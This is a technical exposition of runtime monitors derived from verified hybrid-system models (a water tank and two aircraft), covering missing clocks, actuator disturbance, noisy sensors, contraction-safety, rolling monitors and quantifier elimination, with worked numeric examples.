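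The drawback of this check is that the controller has to fill the tank more slowly. With a level of 5 and a flow of 10, the left side is already 10 at the start of the cycle, so even a correct valve would trigger an alarm as soon as any water flows in. The level can rise by f·ε during the cycle, and the check adds another f·ε. To avoid false alarms, the controller must therefore keep the flow at or below (m − x)/(2ε), which is 5 instead of 10. If the valve again delivers twice the commanded flow, the level after 0.2 seconds is 7. The check passes, correctly this time, because at the commanded flow the level reaches only 8.5 by the end of the cycle.

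The monitor should also compare each reading with the level at the last decision, not with the previous reading. Each comparison allows for up to ε seconds of inflow. With five readings in a cycle, a monitor that compares consecutive readings could accept five times as much water as a full cycle should deliver.

Fewer elapsed times are possible if the engineer knows, for example, that the valve never delivers more than 1.25 times the commanded flow. At a command of 10, the level then needs at least 0.32 seconds to rise from 5 to 9, so at most 0.18 seconds of the cycle remain. The controller can therefore keep less room in reserve, although it must also allow for the extra inflow during the remaining time.

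### Other kinds of uncertain timing

A monitor may also have the exact time of each reading but no record of what happened in between. *Model-Bounded Monitoring of Hybrid Systems* (Waga, André and Hasuo, 2021) gives the example of two vehicles that drive close together and send their positions to a monitor on a remote server at 0, 10 and 20 seconds. The vehicles are apart at all three times but may have touched in between. To check, the monitor uses a bounding model, a deliberately loose description that limits how fast each vehicle can move. The vehicles' possible positions don't overlap in the first ten seconds, so there was no collision then, but they do overlap in the next ten, so the monitor raises an alert.

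This monitor raises an alert if any unsafe behaviour fits the readings, whereas a ModelPlex monitor raises an alarm if no permitted behaviour fits them. Missing information makes more behaviours fit, so this monitor raises more alerts and a ModelPlex monitor raises fewer alarms. For the tank, looking for an unsafe behaviour means checking whether any possible elapsed time would lead to an overflow. This is the same check as requiring the invariant to hold for every possible time.

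Waga and colleagues prove that if their monitor raises no alert, the system was safe, though an alert may be false. The proof assumes that the bounding model includes everything the real system can do, and the monitor doesn't test this assumption. It follows from their definition that readings which fit no behaviour of the bounding model cause no alert, because they fit no unsafe behaviour either. For example, if the bounding model allowed only the exact commanded flow, a tank that reached a level of 9 after 0.2 seconds at a commanded flow of 10 would cause no alert. The ModelPlex monitor with a clock rejects the same step. An engineer could therefore use the ModelPlex monitor to check whether the model still applies, and Waga and colleagues' monitor to check whether the system could have been unsafe given the missing information.

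The search for unsafe behaviours also takes more computation at runtime than the tank's formulas, which need only a few arithmetic operations per reading. Waga and colleagues show that no algorithm can answer their question in every case. Their two algorithms give correct answers when they finish, but may run forever on some inputs. The faster one finished on most of their benchmarks.

In *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay*, Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues (2024) study signals that reach the monitor late. They split the delay into a latency, which is unknown but the same for every signal, and a jitter, which varies from signal to signal within a known bound. In their example, event a must happen within 10 milliseconds and event b must not happen within 20. The monitor receives a at 17.3 milliseconds and b at 27.1. For a to have been on time, its delay must have been at least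 7.3 milliseconds. For b to have been late enough, its delay must have been at most 7.1. Both signals have the same latency, so a difference of 0.2 milliseconds between their delays requires a jitter of at least 0.2. If the jitter is smaller, the system has violated the requirement, whatever the latency was.

With a jitter of up to 0.3 milliseconds, the monitor can't reach a verdict, but it can still establish that the system could have met the requirement only if the latency was between 7 and 7.1 milliseconds. An engineer who later measures a latency of 6 milliseconds on the same connection can conclude that the system violated the requirement.

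The tank's hidden time behaves like jitter because each cycle may have a different length. If all cycles had the same unknown length, the computer could detect more faults by comparing them. Suppose the valve is stuck at a flow of 1, each cycle takes half a second, and the controller commands a flow of 2 and then 4. The level rises by 0.5 both times. Each step passes on its own, but the first implies a cycle of 0.25 seconds and the second a cycle of 0.125 seconds. The computer detects the fault because these lengths differ. It would still miss a valve that always delivers half the commanded flow, because both steps would then imply 0.25 seconds.

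Fränzle and colleagues tested their method on a model of an industrial gear controller and called the first results encouraging. The method checks when events happen and has no equations for physical quantities such as water level. They suggest combining it with methods for inexact measurements, which would suit a tank with both a noisy gauge and an unreliable clock.

More recent work, including *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025), examines which timing requirements a monitor can decide. In *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) give the example of a requirement that every request eventually receives a grant. No monitor can confirm or refute this, because a missing grant may still come and a new request may still go unanswered. If each grant must come within five time units, a monitor can detect a violation as soon as the deadline passes.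 The tank's requirement of a decision at least every ε seconds also sets a deadline. But Amara and colleagues define their requirements over events that carry time stamps, and the tank's computer has no time stamps.

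## Two aircraft: steering errors and a speed known only from noisy readings

The tank's computer didn't need a clock because the safety proof covered every elapsed time the monitor might accept. The same reasoning works for an actuator whose real effect nobody can measure. It also works for a sensor that is always slightly wrong, but only with a stricter controller. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper develops both cases with a model of two aircraft that may be on a collision course.

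### Straight flight or a circle

A computer controls one aircraft, the ownship, while a second aircraft, the intruder, flies straight. Both stay in the same horizontal plane and keep constant speeds, vₒ for the ownship and vᵢ for the intruder. The computer can choose only the ownship's turn rate w, which is 0 for straight flight and 1 for a circular evasion. The coordinates move and turn with the ownship, so it is always at the origin and points along the x axis. The intruder is at (x, y), where x is the distance ahead and y the distance to the left, and θ is the angle between the two headings.

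```
( ( w := 0; ?straight       /* fly straight, if that is safe */
  ∪ w := 1; ?circle );      /* or circle, if that is safe */
  { x′ = vᵢ·cos θ − vₒ + w·y,
    y′ = vᵢ·sin θ − w·x,
    θ′ = −w }               /* let both aircraft move */
)*                          /* decide again */
```

The terms with w are there because the rest of the world appears to rotate when the ownship turns. The words "straight" and "circle" stand for these two conditions:

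```
straight:  vᵢ·sin θ·x − (vᵢ·cos θ − vₒ)·y  >  vₒ + vᵢ
circle:    vᵢ·w·sin θ·x − vᵢ·w·cos θ·y + vₒ·vᵢ·cos θ  >  vₒ·vᵢ + vᵢ·w
```

They look worse than they are. The left side of the first is the relative speed of the two aircraft multiplied by the distance at which they would pass each other. Since the relative speed is never more than vₒ + vᵢ, the condition guarantees a passing distance of more than 1. The second condition guarantees that the intruder's whole path stays more than 1 away from the ownship's circle. (At a speed of 1 and a turn rate of 1, that circle has a radius of 1, so distances here are multiples of the turning radius.)

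Suppose both aircraft fly at speed 1, and the intruder is 5 ahead of the ownship and 5 to its right, flying left across its path. If the ownship flies straight, they collide after 5 time units. The left side of the first condition is 0, but it must be more than 2, so the model forbids straight flight. The left side of the second condition is 5, so the model permits the circle.

The safety claim is that two aircraft that start in different places are never in the same place:

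vₒ = 1 ∧ vᵢ = 1 ∧ x² + y² > 0 → [flight] (x² + y² > 0)

The proof relies on the left side of each condition staying constant during the corresponding manoeuvre. The monitor also checks these constant quantities, because the prover has no usable formula for the curved path. A collision would mean x = y = 0, which makes both conditions false, so no permitted manoeuvre can end in a collision. A permitted manoeuvre also stays permitted, so the pilot can always continue the last one.

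The model is small and has no right turn, so it allows neither manoeuvre when the example is mirrored and the intruder comes from the left. The program then has no runs, and the proof doesn't help the pilot.

### A turn rate that nobody measures

A real aircraft doesn't turn at exactly the commanded rate. Mitsch and Platzer model this by having the controller choose a command, letting the actual effect take any value within Δ of it, and making the motion follow the actual effect. Here Δ bounds the actuator disturbance, not a sensor error. They assume the disturbance stays constant between decisions.

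The computer knows the command and can read the intruder's relative position and heading, but it has no reading of the actual turn rate. The monitor therefore can't check whether the turn rate was within bounds. It checks whether some turn rate within bounds would explain everything that the computer did read:

⟨α⟩ (there is a w⁺ such that all next-state values match)

Here α is one cycle of the model, including the disturbance. Suppose the command is 1, Δ is 0.1 and the readings are half a time unit apart. If θ has changed by 0.46 radians, a turn rate of 0.92 would explain the change, and the monitor accepts the step if that rate also fits the intruder's new position. If θ has changed by only 0.40 radians, the rate must have been 0.8, and the monitor raises an alarm.

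Theorem 3 in the paper guarantees that an inductive invariant of the model with the disturbance still holds after any step the monitor accepts. The theorem assumes that the invariant holds before the step, that it does not include the hidden effect, and that everything the model treats as constant stays constant.

The proof is the same as for the tank's hidden stopwatch. At least one turn rate is consistent with the readings, so the invariant holds at the end of the model's run with that rate. The real turn rate may be different, but this doesn't matter because the turn rate does not appear in the invariant.

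For the two aircraft, the invariant x² + y² > 0 meets this requirement, but not every invariant does. The one that Prebet and colleagues use for highway driving contains the accelerations of both cars, which their network doesn't receive, so they need a separate proof to remove the accelerations.

The other assumption, that the disturbed model is safe, is harder to meet than it seems. In the example that Mitsch and Platzer print, the actual turn rate can be anything from 0 to Δ times the command, rather than within Δ of the command, while the condition for circling still uses the commanded rate of 1. With the intruder 5 ahead and 5 to the right, this model permits both the circle and an actual turn rate of 0. The aircraft then flies straight into the collision that the circle was meant to avoid. No invariant can rule this out, so Theorem 3 doesn't apply to the example until someone tightens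 the condition. The example still shows what the monitor formula looks like.

One remedy is to require the condition for every turn rate that the disturbance allows. If the actual rate lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the worst case is 0.9, which gives the largest circle, with a radius of about 1.11. An intruder that crosses at a right angle must then do so more than 2.11 ahead of the ownship instead of 2. The increase is small, but the condition may now stop holding while the ownship circles. If the ownship turns at 0.9 whenever it approaches the intruder's path and at 1.1 whenever it moves away, each full circle ends about 0.4 closer to the path, so continuing the last manoeuvre is no longer a fallback that always works.

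### Every speed for the controller, some speed for the monitor

In the second extension of the model, steering is exact, but the ownship gets the intruder's speed only from a sensor that can be off by up to Δ. With Δ = 0.1, a reading of 0.55 means the true speed is between 0.45 and 0.65.

Suppose the intruder is 5 ahead and 1 to the right, again flying left, and the ownship's speed is 1. The condition for straight flight simplifies to vᵢ > 0.5. A fast intruder crosses well ahead of the ownship, but one with speed 0.2 would reach the crossing point at the same time as the ownship. The controller must allow for every true speed consistent with the reading, so it can fly straight only if the reading is above 0.6. With a reading of 0.55, for example, the true speed may be 0.45.

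The noise can therefore raise the intruder speed above which the ownship is sure to be allowed to fly straight by up to 2Δ. With an exact sensor, the ownship could fly straight whenever the intruder's speed was above 0.5. The noisy sensor may read 0.6 when the true speed is 0.7, and that reading is too low to allow flying straight, so the ownship is sure to be allowed to do so only when the true speed is above 0.7.

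The circle needs no extra allowance for the uncertain speed. The intruder's speed appears in every term of the second condition, so it cancels as long as it is positive. It cancels because the circle keeps clear of the intruder's whole path, so it doesn't matter when the intruder flies along it.

A monitor that required every speed near the first reading to fit later readings would raise false alarms. Suppose the reading of 0.55 is followed by one of 0.60. A true speed of 0.45 could not have produced the second reading, so this monitor would raise an alarm, even though both readings are normal for a speed of 0.55. The monitor should raise an alarm only if no speed explains both. Conversely, a controller whose action had to be safe for only one possible speed would fly straight when the reading was 0.45, because the intruder's speed might be 0.55.

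Mitsch and Platzer therefore prove, before the system runs, that the model is safe for every possible true value near a reading. While the system runs, the monitor checks that at least one possible true value near each reading fits the model. *Runtime model validation for partially-observable hybrid systems* (2021), a patent on the method, claims the same division between proof and monitoring.

### Contraction and the pairwise monitor

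It isn't obvious that the existence of some speed that explains the readings is enough for safety. That speed may not be the true speed, and what holds for one may not hold for the other. This difference didn't matter for the hidden turn rate, because the invariant didn't mention the turn rate. It often matters for a noisy sensor, because the invariant may involve the quantity being measured. For example, the water tank's invariant is about the level that the gauge measures.

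The solution is a contraction, as for the missing clock: the invariant must hold for every true value compatible with the current measurement. With J for the invariant, y for the true value and ŷ for the reading:

for all y from ŷ − Δ to ŷ + Δ: J

For a tank with a capacity of 1 and Δ = 0.05, the invariant requires the true level to be at most 1, and the contraction requires the reading to be at most 0.95. The name "contraction" fits because the range of acceptable readings is narrower than the range of safe levels.

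A model is contraction-safe if every control cycle preserves the contraction, meaning that whenever the invariant holds for all values near one reading, it also holds for all values near the next, whatever error the next reading has. In every cycle of the models this definition covers, the controller first decides based on the last reading, then the physical motion runs for a fixed time ε, and finally the sensor delivers a new reading.

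The pairwise monitor compares two consecutive readings:

there is a y from ŷ − Δ to ŷ + Δ with ⟨α⟩ (there is a y⁺ such that all next-state values match)

The first "there is" picks a possible true value near the old reading. The model then runs from that value, and it must be able to produce the new reading. For an intruder whose speed is constant, the part about the speed comes down to a single comparison: two consecutive readings may differ by at most 2Δ. (The formula also contains the two positions, which this example treats as exact. A computer with exact positions could work out the speed from them, so the example is mainly useful for its simplicity. The theorems extend to several noisy quantities at once.)

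Theorem 4 assumes that the model is contraction-safe, that the sensor's error is at most Δ, and that the contraction holds before the step. Under these assumptions, if the pairwise monitor accepts the step, the invariant holds for the true state afterwards.

The proof uses the monitor's finding that, in the model, an explaining run leads from some value near the first reading to the second reading. The invariant holds for all values near the first reading, so it holds for that starting value, whether or not it is the true one. Because the model is contraction-safe, the invariant also holds for all values near the second reading once the run ends. These include the true value because the sensor is within its specification. The contraction now holds for the second reading, and the same argument covers the next step.

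Contraction-safety restricts the controller further, as the tank example shows. At a reading of 0.6, the true level may be 0.65. With 2 seconds between decisions, a controller that only has to keep the true level at or below 1 may choose an inflow of up to 0.175, as before. But that inflow could fill the tank and produce a next reading of 1.05, and the contraction allows at most 0.95. The true level must therefore be at most 0.90 at the end of the cycle, which limits the inflow to 0.125. The controller needs a margin of 3Δ instead of Δ, with one Δ each for the error in the old reading, the error in the new reading and the contraction itself. At a reading of 0.95, it has to drain the tank at 0.05 or faster.

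The contraction needs its own proof, even if the controller has already been proved safe. Existing safety proofs usually place the measurement before the control decision and use an invariant about true values only. Mitsch and Platzer prove that this kind of invariant still holds when the measurement moves to the end of the cycle, where the monitor needs it, but the contraction also involves the reading. They describe the design of controllers that meet the requirement as a research field outside the scope of their paper. For a learned controller, the larger margin narrows the envelope and so causes more unnecessary overrides.

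The aircraft don't need this extra margin, because their invariant is only that they are in different places, which doesn't depend on the speed. The controller therefore only has to check its two conditions for every speed near the reading.

### Slow drift

The pairwise monitor keeps only the last reading. At each step it searches for a new explanation, so the speed that explains readings one and two can differ from the one that explains readings two and three. A quantity that should be constant can therefore drift without triggering an alarm.

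Mitsch and Platzer calculate that after n accepted steps, the true value may differ from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1). The readings can move by 2Δ at each step, for a total of 2Δn, and the true value can differ from the reading by Δ at both the beginning and the end, which adds 2Δ. With Δ = 0.1, the deviation can reach 0.8 after three steps and 2.2 after ten, for an aircraft whose real speed may be 0.5.

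For a single step the formula gives 4Δ. Another proposition in the same paper gives 2Δ, which is correct for readings but too small for true values. Suppose the intruder's speed jumps from 0.4 to 0.8 while the sensor reading rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Both errors are within 0.1 and the readings differ by 0.2, so the monitor accepts the step, although the true speed has changed by 0.4.

The paper illustrates drift with an intruder at a speed of 0.5 and Δ = 0.1. The readings scatter normally at first, but the speed drifts at times 6 and 7. The pairwise monitor accepts both readings and raises an alarm only at time 8, when a single change exceeds 0.2.

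Theorem 4 still holds during the drift, so the ownship is safe at every accepted reading. But the model assumes that the intruder keeps its speed, and if that speed changes, permission to fly straight gives little assurance of future safety. A controller could leave enough room for the whole deviation of 2Δ(n + 1), but Mitsch and Platzer note that it would then hardly be able to move.

### Keeping the history in two numbers

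A better remedy is to remember which speeds earlier readings have ruled out. Suppose the speed sensor, with Δ = 0.1, reads 0.45, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.70 for an intruder whose speed should be constant.

| Reading | Change | Pairwise monitor | Speeds near this reading | Speeds near all readings so far | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | | | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.55 | |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | accepted | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.55 | accepted |
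| 0.62 | 0.07 | accepted | 0.52 to 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.55 | accepted |
| 0.70 | 0.08 | accepted | 0.60 to 0.80 | none | rejected |

Every change is well below the permitted 0.2, so the pairwise monitor accepts every step. But the first reading requires a speed of at most 0.55 and the fourth requires at least 0.60, so no constant speed fits both.

Mitsch and Platzer's rolling monitor finds this contradiction without storing the list of readings. It keeps two numbers, l and u, which say how far below and above the current reading the true value may lie. At the start they are −Δ and Δ. For a constant speed, each new reading updates them as follows:

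```
l = max(−Δ, old reading − new reading + old l)
u = min( Δ, old reading − new reading + old u)
```

After the second reading in the table, l is −0.1 and u is 0, so the speed lies between 0.45 and 0.55. After the third, l is −0.1 and u is −0.07. The fourth would lower u to −0.15, which is below l, so no possible speed remains and the monitor raises an alarm. If the measured quantity changes, as the level in a tank does, the estimator first shifts the range by the change the model predicts.

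When the speed is supposed to be constant, the procedure only has to compare the highest reading so far with the lowest and raise an alarm if they differ by more than 2Δ. The true speed then cannot move more than 4Δ from its starting value without an alarm, however many steps pass. Over ten steps with Δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.4 instead of 2.2.

Theorem 5 extends the guarantee to this monitor. The model must be contraction-safe for the range from l to u instead of −Δ to Δ, and the range must never widen from one reading to the next. If the contraction holds at the start and the monitor accepts the step, the invariant holds for the true state.

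The history can also make the controller less cautious. Suppose the sensor shows 0.62 and then 0.47, and the intruder is again 5 ahead and 1 to the right, so straight flight requires a speed above 0.5. The second reading alone would allow a speed as low as 0.37, so the ownship would have to circle. Together, the two readings leave only speeds from 0.52 to 0.57, so the ownship can fly straight.

The early alarm depends on assuming that the speed is constant. If the intruder may change its speed by 0.02 between readings, the estimator must widen its range by 0.02 on each side before each comparison. In the example, speeds from 0.60 to 0.61 then remain possible at the fourth reading, and there is no alarm. Theorem 5 also does not cover this estimator, because its range can grow. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) reports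 a similar effect for monitors of timed events, where assumptions about the system led to earlier verdicts and made it possible to monitor properties that involve unobservable events.

An alarm can mean either that the intruder has accelerated or that the sensor has started to drift. The difference may not matter much for the ownship. If the condition for the circle holds, circling is safe in both cases, because its safety depends on the intruder's path and not on the intruder's speed.

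### Errors that stay the same

A single Δ covers two different kinds of error. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) separates them, following an ISO standard. One is an unknown offset that is the same for every reading, like that of a badly calibrated gauge. The other is random and new for each reading.

In their example, a warehouse robot adds up measured distances to keep track of its position, and a fixed offset makes up nine-tenths of the largest possible error. If the speed sensor's error were divided in the same way, its offset could be up to 0.09 and its random error up to 0.01. Two readings of a constant speed could then differ by at most 0.02. A monitor that used this limit would reject the change from 0.45 to 0.55 at the second reading, two readings before the rolling monitor.

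A constant offset also limits what the controller can learn from the history. Mitsch and Platzer expect the estimate to improve with more measurements because readings typically vary. This is true of random errors, which eventually push some readings towards each end of the range, but readings that share an offset stay close together, however many there are. With an offset of up to 0.09, the remaining range of speeds is always at least 0.18 wide, compared with 0.2 after a single reading. The rolling monitor is still correct, since it never excludes the true speed, but the controller gains almost nothing from it. The simulations in the 2018 paper don't cover this case because they drew each sensor error independently.

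The robot example also shows the value of using earlier measurements. The robot must stay inside a safe area, and at two points of its route the range of its possible positions crosses the boundary. Checking each point separately raises no alarm, because too little of the range lies outside (the threshold in the example is 65 percent). But the robot can have been inside at the first point only if the calibration error was positive, which contradicts the measurement at the second. Since the calibration error is the same at both points, the robot must have left the area at some point. Finkbeiner and colleagues detect this with a constraint solver that examines the complete record afterwards. Doing the same while the robot is running would in general require storing the equations for all earlier steps, and they considered it more important to keep memory use fixed.

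The absence of an alarm also guarantees less for the robot than for the aircraft. Even analyzing the complete record shows only that some path consistent with the measurements was safe, and the robot may have taken a different one. Mitsch and Platzer's aircraft monitors also look for just one explanation of the measurements, but the contraction proof already covers all the other possible true values.

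### If the sensor errs by more than Δ

Theorems 4 and 5 assume that the sensor always stays within its specification, but real data links break this assumption. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, 2026) notes that dropped telemetry in unmanned aircraft can cause spurious readings, and that engineers then have to tune their monitors by hand. It also mentions messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order. For a constant speed, the order makes no difference because the highest and lowest readings stay the same. For a quantity that changes, such as the level in a tank, a monitor that compares the wrong two readings may raise a false alarm or miss a real deviation.

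A very large sensor error usually triggers an alarm. An error slightly above Δ can do more harm, and using past readings makes it worse. Suppose the intruder's true speed is 0.45 and the sensor, which should be accurate to 0.1, shows 0.61. The monitor rules out speeds below 0.51. The next reading is 0.50, which is within the specification. The remaining range is 0.51 to 0.60, so neither monitor raises an alarm, and the controller may fly straight if the intruder is 5 ahead and 1 to the right. A controller using only the second reading would have allowed for a speed of 0.40 and circled. The rolling monitor detects the error only when a reading falls below 0.41.

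In this example, the aircraft would still pass each other at a distance of 1.14 because the condition for straight flight is stricter than necessary. However, the proof no longer guarantees a safe distance.

Mitsch and Platzer rely on sensor fusion to satisfy the assumption. The computer combines readings from several sensors so that it can detect a faulty one and correct outliers before they reach the monitor. The guarantee then also depends on the fusion software, which their proof doesn't cover.

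The engineer can instead choose a larger Δ, but this restricts the controller more and makes the monitor less sensitive. With Δ = 0.2, the ownship in the crossing example may fly straight only at readings above 0.7 instead of 0.6. The readings 0.45, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.70 are then all compatible with a constant speed between 0.50 and 0.65, so the rolling monitor no longer detects the drift that it previously detected at the fourth reading. In the tank, where contraction-safety multiplies the margin by three, doubling Δ from 0.05 to 0.1 reduces the largest permitted inflow at a reading of 0.6 from 0.125 to 0.05. If a sensor's errors have no firm upper limit, no Δ is large enough, and the monitor needs a different kind of guarantee.

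## Five models compared: simplifying a monitor until it can run

The prover has to remove the "there is" from a condition such as "there is a speed that is consistent with both readings" before an aircraft's computer can check it. This takes a few lines of arithmetic for the tank, but it can be the hardest part of the derivation for larger models.

### Why hidden variables leave quantifiers behind

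The tank's first derivation had no hidden quantities, so inserting the recorded values f⁺ and t⁺ removed every "there is". A hidden variable has no recorded value to insert, so removing its "there is" requires quantifier elimination, which rewrites a formula with "there is" or "for all" over real numbers into an equivalent one without them.

Take the tank with a gauge that may be off by Δ and exactly ε seconds between readings. The computer has the old reading x̂, the new reading x̂⁺ and the flow f⁺, but not the true level x at the start of the cycle. The step fits the model if there is an x with

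```
x ≥ x̂ − Δ,   x ≥ x̂⁺ − f⁺·ε − Δ,   x ≥ 0,   x ≥ −f⁺·ε
x ≤ x̂ + Δ,   x ≤ x̂⁺ − f⁺·ε + Δ
```

The bounds with x̂ keep x within Δ of the old reading. Those with x̂⁺ keep the level at the end of the cycle, x + f⁺·ε, within Δ of the new reading. The last two bounds in the first line keep the level from falling below empty.

Such an x exists exactly when no lower bound is greater than any upper bound. Four lower bounds and two upper bounds give eight comparisons, none of which contains x. Two of the eight are always true (for example, x̂ − Δ ≤ x̂ + Δ), which leaves six. Two of these six together require the new reading to lie within 2Δ of x̂ + f⁺·ε. For example, if the old reading is 0.6, the flow is 0.1 for two seconds and Δ = 0.05, the monitor accepts new readings from 0.7 to 0.9.

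Pairing bounds this way causes no trouble in the tank, but the number of comparisons can grow quickly with more hidden variables. Ten lower and ten upper bounds give 100 comparisons. If half of those bound a second hidden variable from below and half from above, eliminating it gives 2,500 comparisons, and a third variable of the same kind gives more than 1.5 million. This growth is called doubly exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially with the number of variables. Davenport and Heintz proved in 1988 that no method of quantifier elimination over the real numbers can avoid it in the worst case.

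### Making the problem smaller first

Most monitors are far from the worst case, and the prover can keep them there by simplifying the formula before it eliminates anything. The cheapest step is to substitute a recorded value:

```
there is an f with −1 ≤ f ≤ 3 and f⁺ = f
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ 3
```

This works only if the program does not change f after choosing it. If the program then adds 1 to f, the recorded value is one higher than the value the bounds apply to, and the correct monitor accepts an f⁺ from 0 to 4. *Runtime model validation for partially-observable hybrid systems* therefore allows the substitution only when the program does not change the variable afterward. For the unknown duration of a physical motion, the patent lists three options. The prover can insert the stopwatch reading, if there is one. It can keep the duration as an unknown, which is always correct but may produce a monitor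 that is harder to evaluate. Or it can eliminate the duration immediately, as in the tank without a clock.

The next two steps rely on the typical shape of a controller. Suppose the tank's inlet is either closed or lets in 0.1, with two seconds between readings, and let "near" mean "within Δ of". Each option of the controller becomes one side of an "or", and "there is" can move inside:

```
there is an x near x̂ with (f⁺ = 0 ∧ x near x̂⁺) ∨ (f⁺ = 0.1 ∧ x + 0.2 near x̂⁺)
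(there is an x near x̂ with f⁺ = 0 ∧ x near x̂⁺) ∨ (there is an x near x̂ with f⁺ = 0.1 ∧ x + 0.2 near x̂⁺)
```

A level satisfies the first line exactly when it satisfies at least one side of the "or", so the solver gets two small problems instead of one large one. To split the formula this way everywhere, the prover first has to move every "or" to the outside, which can make the formula longer.

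Conditions that don't mention the hidden variable can then leave the scope of "there is":

```
there is an x near x̂ with f⁺ = 0 ∧ x near x̂⁺
f⁺ = 0 ∧ (there is an x near x̂ with x near x̂⁺)
```

This step removes a lot, because a controller can use only what it can read, so the hidden variable occurs in only a few parts of a monitor, as Mitsch and Platzer observe. In the example, the solver only has to determine when some level is within Δ of both readings, which is true when the readings differ by at most 2Δ.

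Finally, the prover tidies up the arithmetic. Since Δ is never negative, it can shorten

```
x̂⁺ − x̂ ≤ 0·ε + 2·Δ ∧ 0 ≤ 2·Δ
x̂⁺ − x̂ ≤ 2·Δ
```

Moving "there is" inside an "and" is wrong, though it looks as obvious as the steps above. It changes "there is a level near both readings", which some pairs of readings fail, into "there is a level near the old reading, and there is a level near the new reading", which is true for any two readings. With the inlet closed, a monitor built on the second version would accept a jump from 0.3 to 0.9. It would appear to work but never raise an alarm about the level. A mistake that makes the formula too strict is less serious because it only causes false alarms.

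For this reason, the prover applies each step as part of a proof. Mitsch and Platzer state the two rules about "there is" as equivalences, so applying them cannot make a monitor weaker or stricter. But KeYmaera X passes the remaining quantifiers to an external solver, such as Mathematica, so the monitor is correct only if the solver's answer is correct.

### Curved motion

These steps also need a formula for the motion. The tank's level changes linearly with time, but when the ownship circles, the intruder's relative position depends on the sine and cosine of the elapsed time. Quantifier elimination works with addition, multiplication and comparison, so it can't remove an unknown time from inside a sine. Many other differential equations have no closed-form solution.

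However, the safety proof for the aircraft never uses the exact path. It uses differential invariants, which are conditions that hold throughout the motion, such as "this quantity stays constant". Mitsch and Platzer therefore derive the monitor from a looser model, in which a jump replaces the differential equation:

```
x₀ := x;            /* remember where the motion starts */
?Q;                 /* the motion's limits hold */
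x := *;             /* go anywhere */
?(Q ∧ R(x, x₀))     /* where the limits and invariants hold */
```

Here x stands for all the variables that change during the motion, Q for limits such as "the tank is never below empty", and R for the differential invariants, which relate the end of the motion to its start. The elapsed time and the equation no longer appear.

If both aircraft fly at speed 1, the constant quantity for the circle is

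sin θ·x − cos θ·y + cos θ.

Geometrically, this is the distance from the centre of the ownship's circle to the intruder's path. The monitor accepts a circling step if this distance is more than 2 at the start and unchanged at the end.

This allows behaviour that the original model excludes. Suppose the intruder is 5 ahead of the ownship and 5 to its right, flying left, so the distance from the ownship to the intruder's path is 5. The next reading shows the same angle between the headings, but the intruder is now 5 straight ahead. In the model, the angle is the same only after a whole number of circles, and the intruder flies about 6.28 to the left during each circle, so no run of the model leads to this reading. The monitor accepts it anyway because the intruder is still on the same path. It would also accept an intruder that brakes, speeds up or flies backwards along that path. None of this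 endangers the ownship, since its circle keeps clear of the whole path.

In straight flight, the monitor is less tolerant, because it matters which aircraft crosses first. For an intruder that crosses at a right angle at speed 1, the constant quantity is x + y. If the intruder starts 5 ahead and 1 to the right, the sum is 5 − 1 = 4. One time unit later, it should be 4 straight ahead, so the sum is still 4. If it has slowed to 0.2, it is 4 ahead and 0.8 to the right, so the sum is 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the monitor raises an alarm.

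The monitor can therefore accept a step that the original model could not have produced, as long as the step stays in the region that the safety proof relied on. Theorem 6 in the 2018 paper states that the loop invariant holds after any step the monitor accepts, provided that it held before the step, the model is safe and the differential invariants are provable.

As printed, the theorem requires too little of R. A condition that is always true is also provable, and a monitor built from it would accept any motion. For the argument to hold, R must be strong enough to preserve the loop invariant without relying on the differential equation. The two constant quantities for the aircraft are strong enough, since they alone rule out a collision during a permitted manoeuvre.

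An unknown intruder speed v brings quantifier elimination back. In straight flight with a right-angle crossing, the condition that the quantity stays constant becomes

v·(x − x⁺) = y⁺ − y.

If x has changed, the only possible speed is (y⁺ − y)/(x − x⁺), which the monitor can compare with the speed readings. If x hasn't changed, this formula would divide by zero, so the monitor has to check that y hasn't changed either. If it hasn't, every speed fits. The finished monitor has to cover both cases. For other crossing angles, v is multiplied by longer expressions, and each one that may be positive, negative or zero can add more cases.

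### Five models with sensor error

Mitsch and Platzer ran the procedure on the two aircraft, the water tank, train control, road traffic control (the motorway speed limits from their earlier evaluation) and the ground robot. They derived monitors for the original version of each model, a version with actuator disturbance and a version with sensor error.

In the original models, every variable has a reading. The monitor has 19 operators for the tank, the same number as the formula derived for it earlier, 46 for the aircraft, 74 for the train and 197 for road traffic. Sensor error makes them longer:

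| Model with sensor error | Operators before elimination | Operators after elimination | Growth | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 35 | 100 | 2.9 times | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Two aircraft | 102 | 169 | 1.7 times | 1 | 0.81 |
| Train control | 137 | 206 | 1.5 times | 1 | 0.98 |
| Road traffic | 208 | 877 | 4.2 times | not simulated | not simulated |
| Ground robot | 513 | 10,980 | 21 times | not simulated | not simulated |

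Actuator disturbance adds much less complexity in the tank, where elimination increases the operator count from 25 to 30. The hidden flow is a single unknown, and two exact levels nearly determine it. A noisy gauge leaves the level uncertain at both ends of the cycle.

The number of variables doesn't explain the growth. The models with sensor error have 9 variables for the aircraft, 10 for the train, 11 for road traffic and 15 for the robot. Road traffic has only one more variable than the train, but its finished monitor is more than four times as long. How the hidden variable enters the formula probably matters more, since a variable that is only added to other terms leads to fewer cases than one that is multiplied.

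The robot's monitor comes closest to the feared explosion. Its derivation took 152,810 proof steps, compared with 1,383 for the tank. On a 2.4 GHz Intel Core i7, it took more than half an hour, compared with a few seconds for the tank and about three minutes for road traffic. The final simplification of the robot's formula then hit a two-minute time limit, so 10,980 operators is the length at which simplification stopped, and an equivalent formula may be much shorter. In the earlier evaluation, a better method had already greatly shortened the controller monitor for the motorway speed limits.

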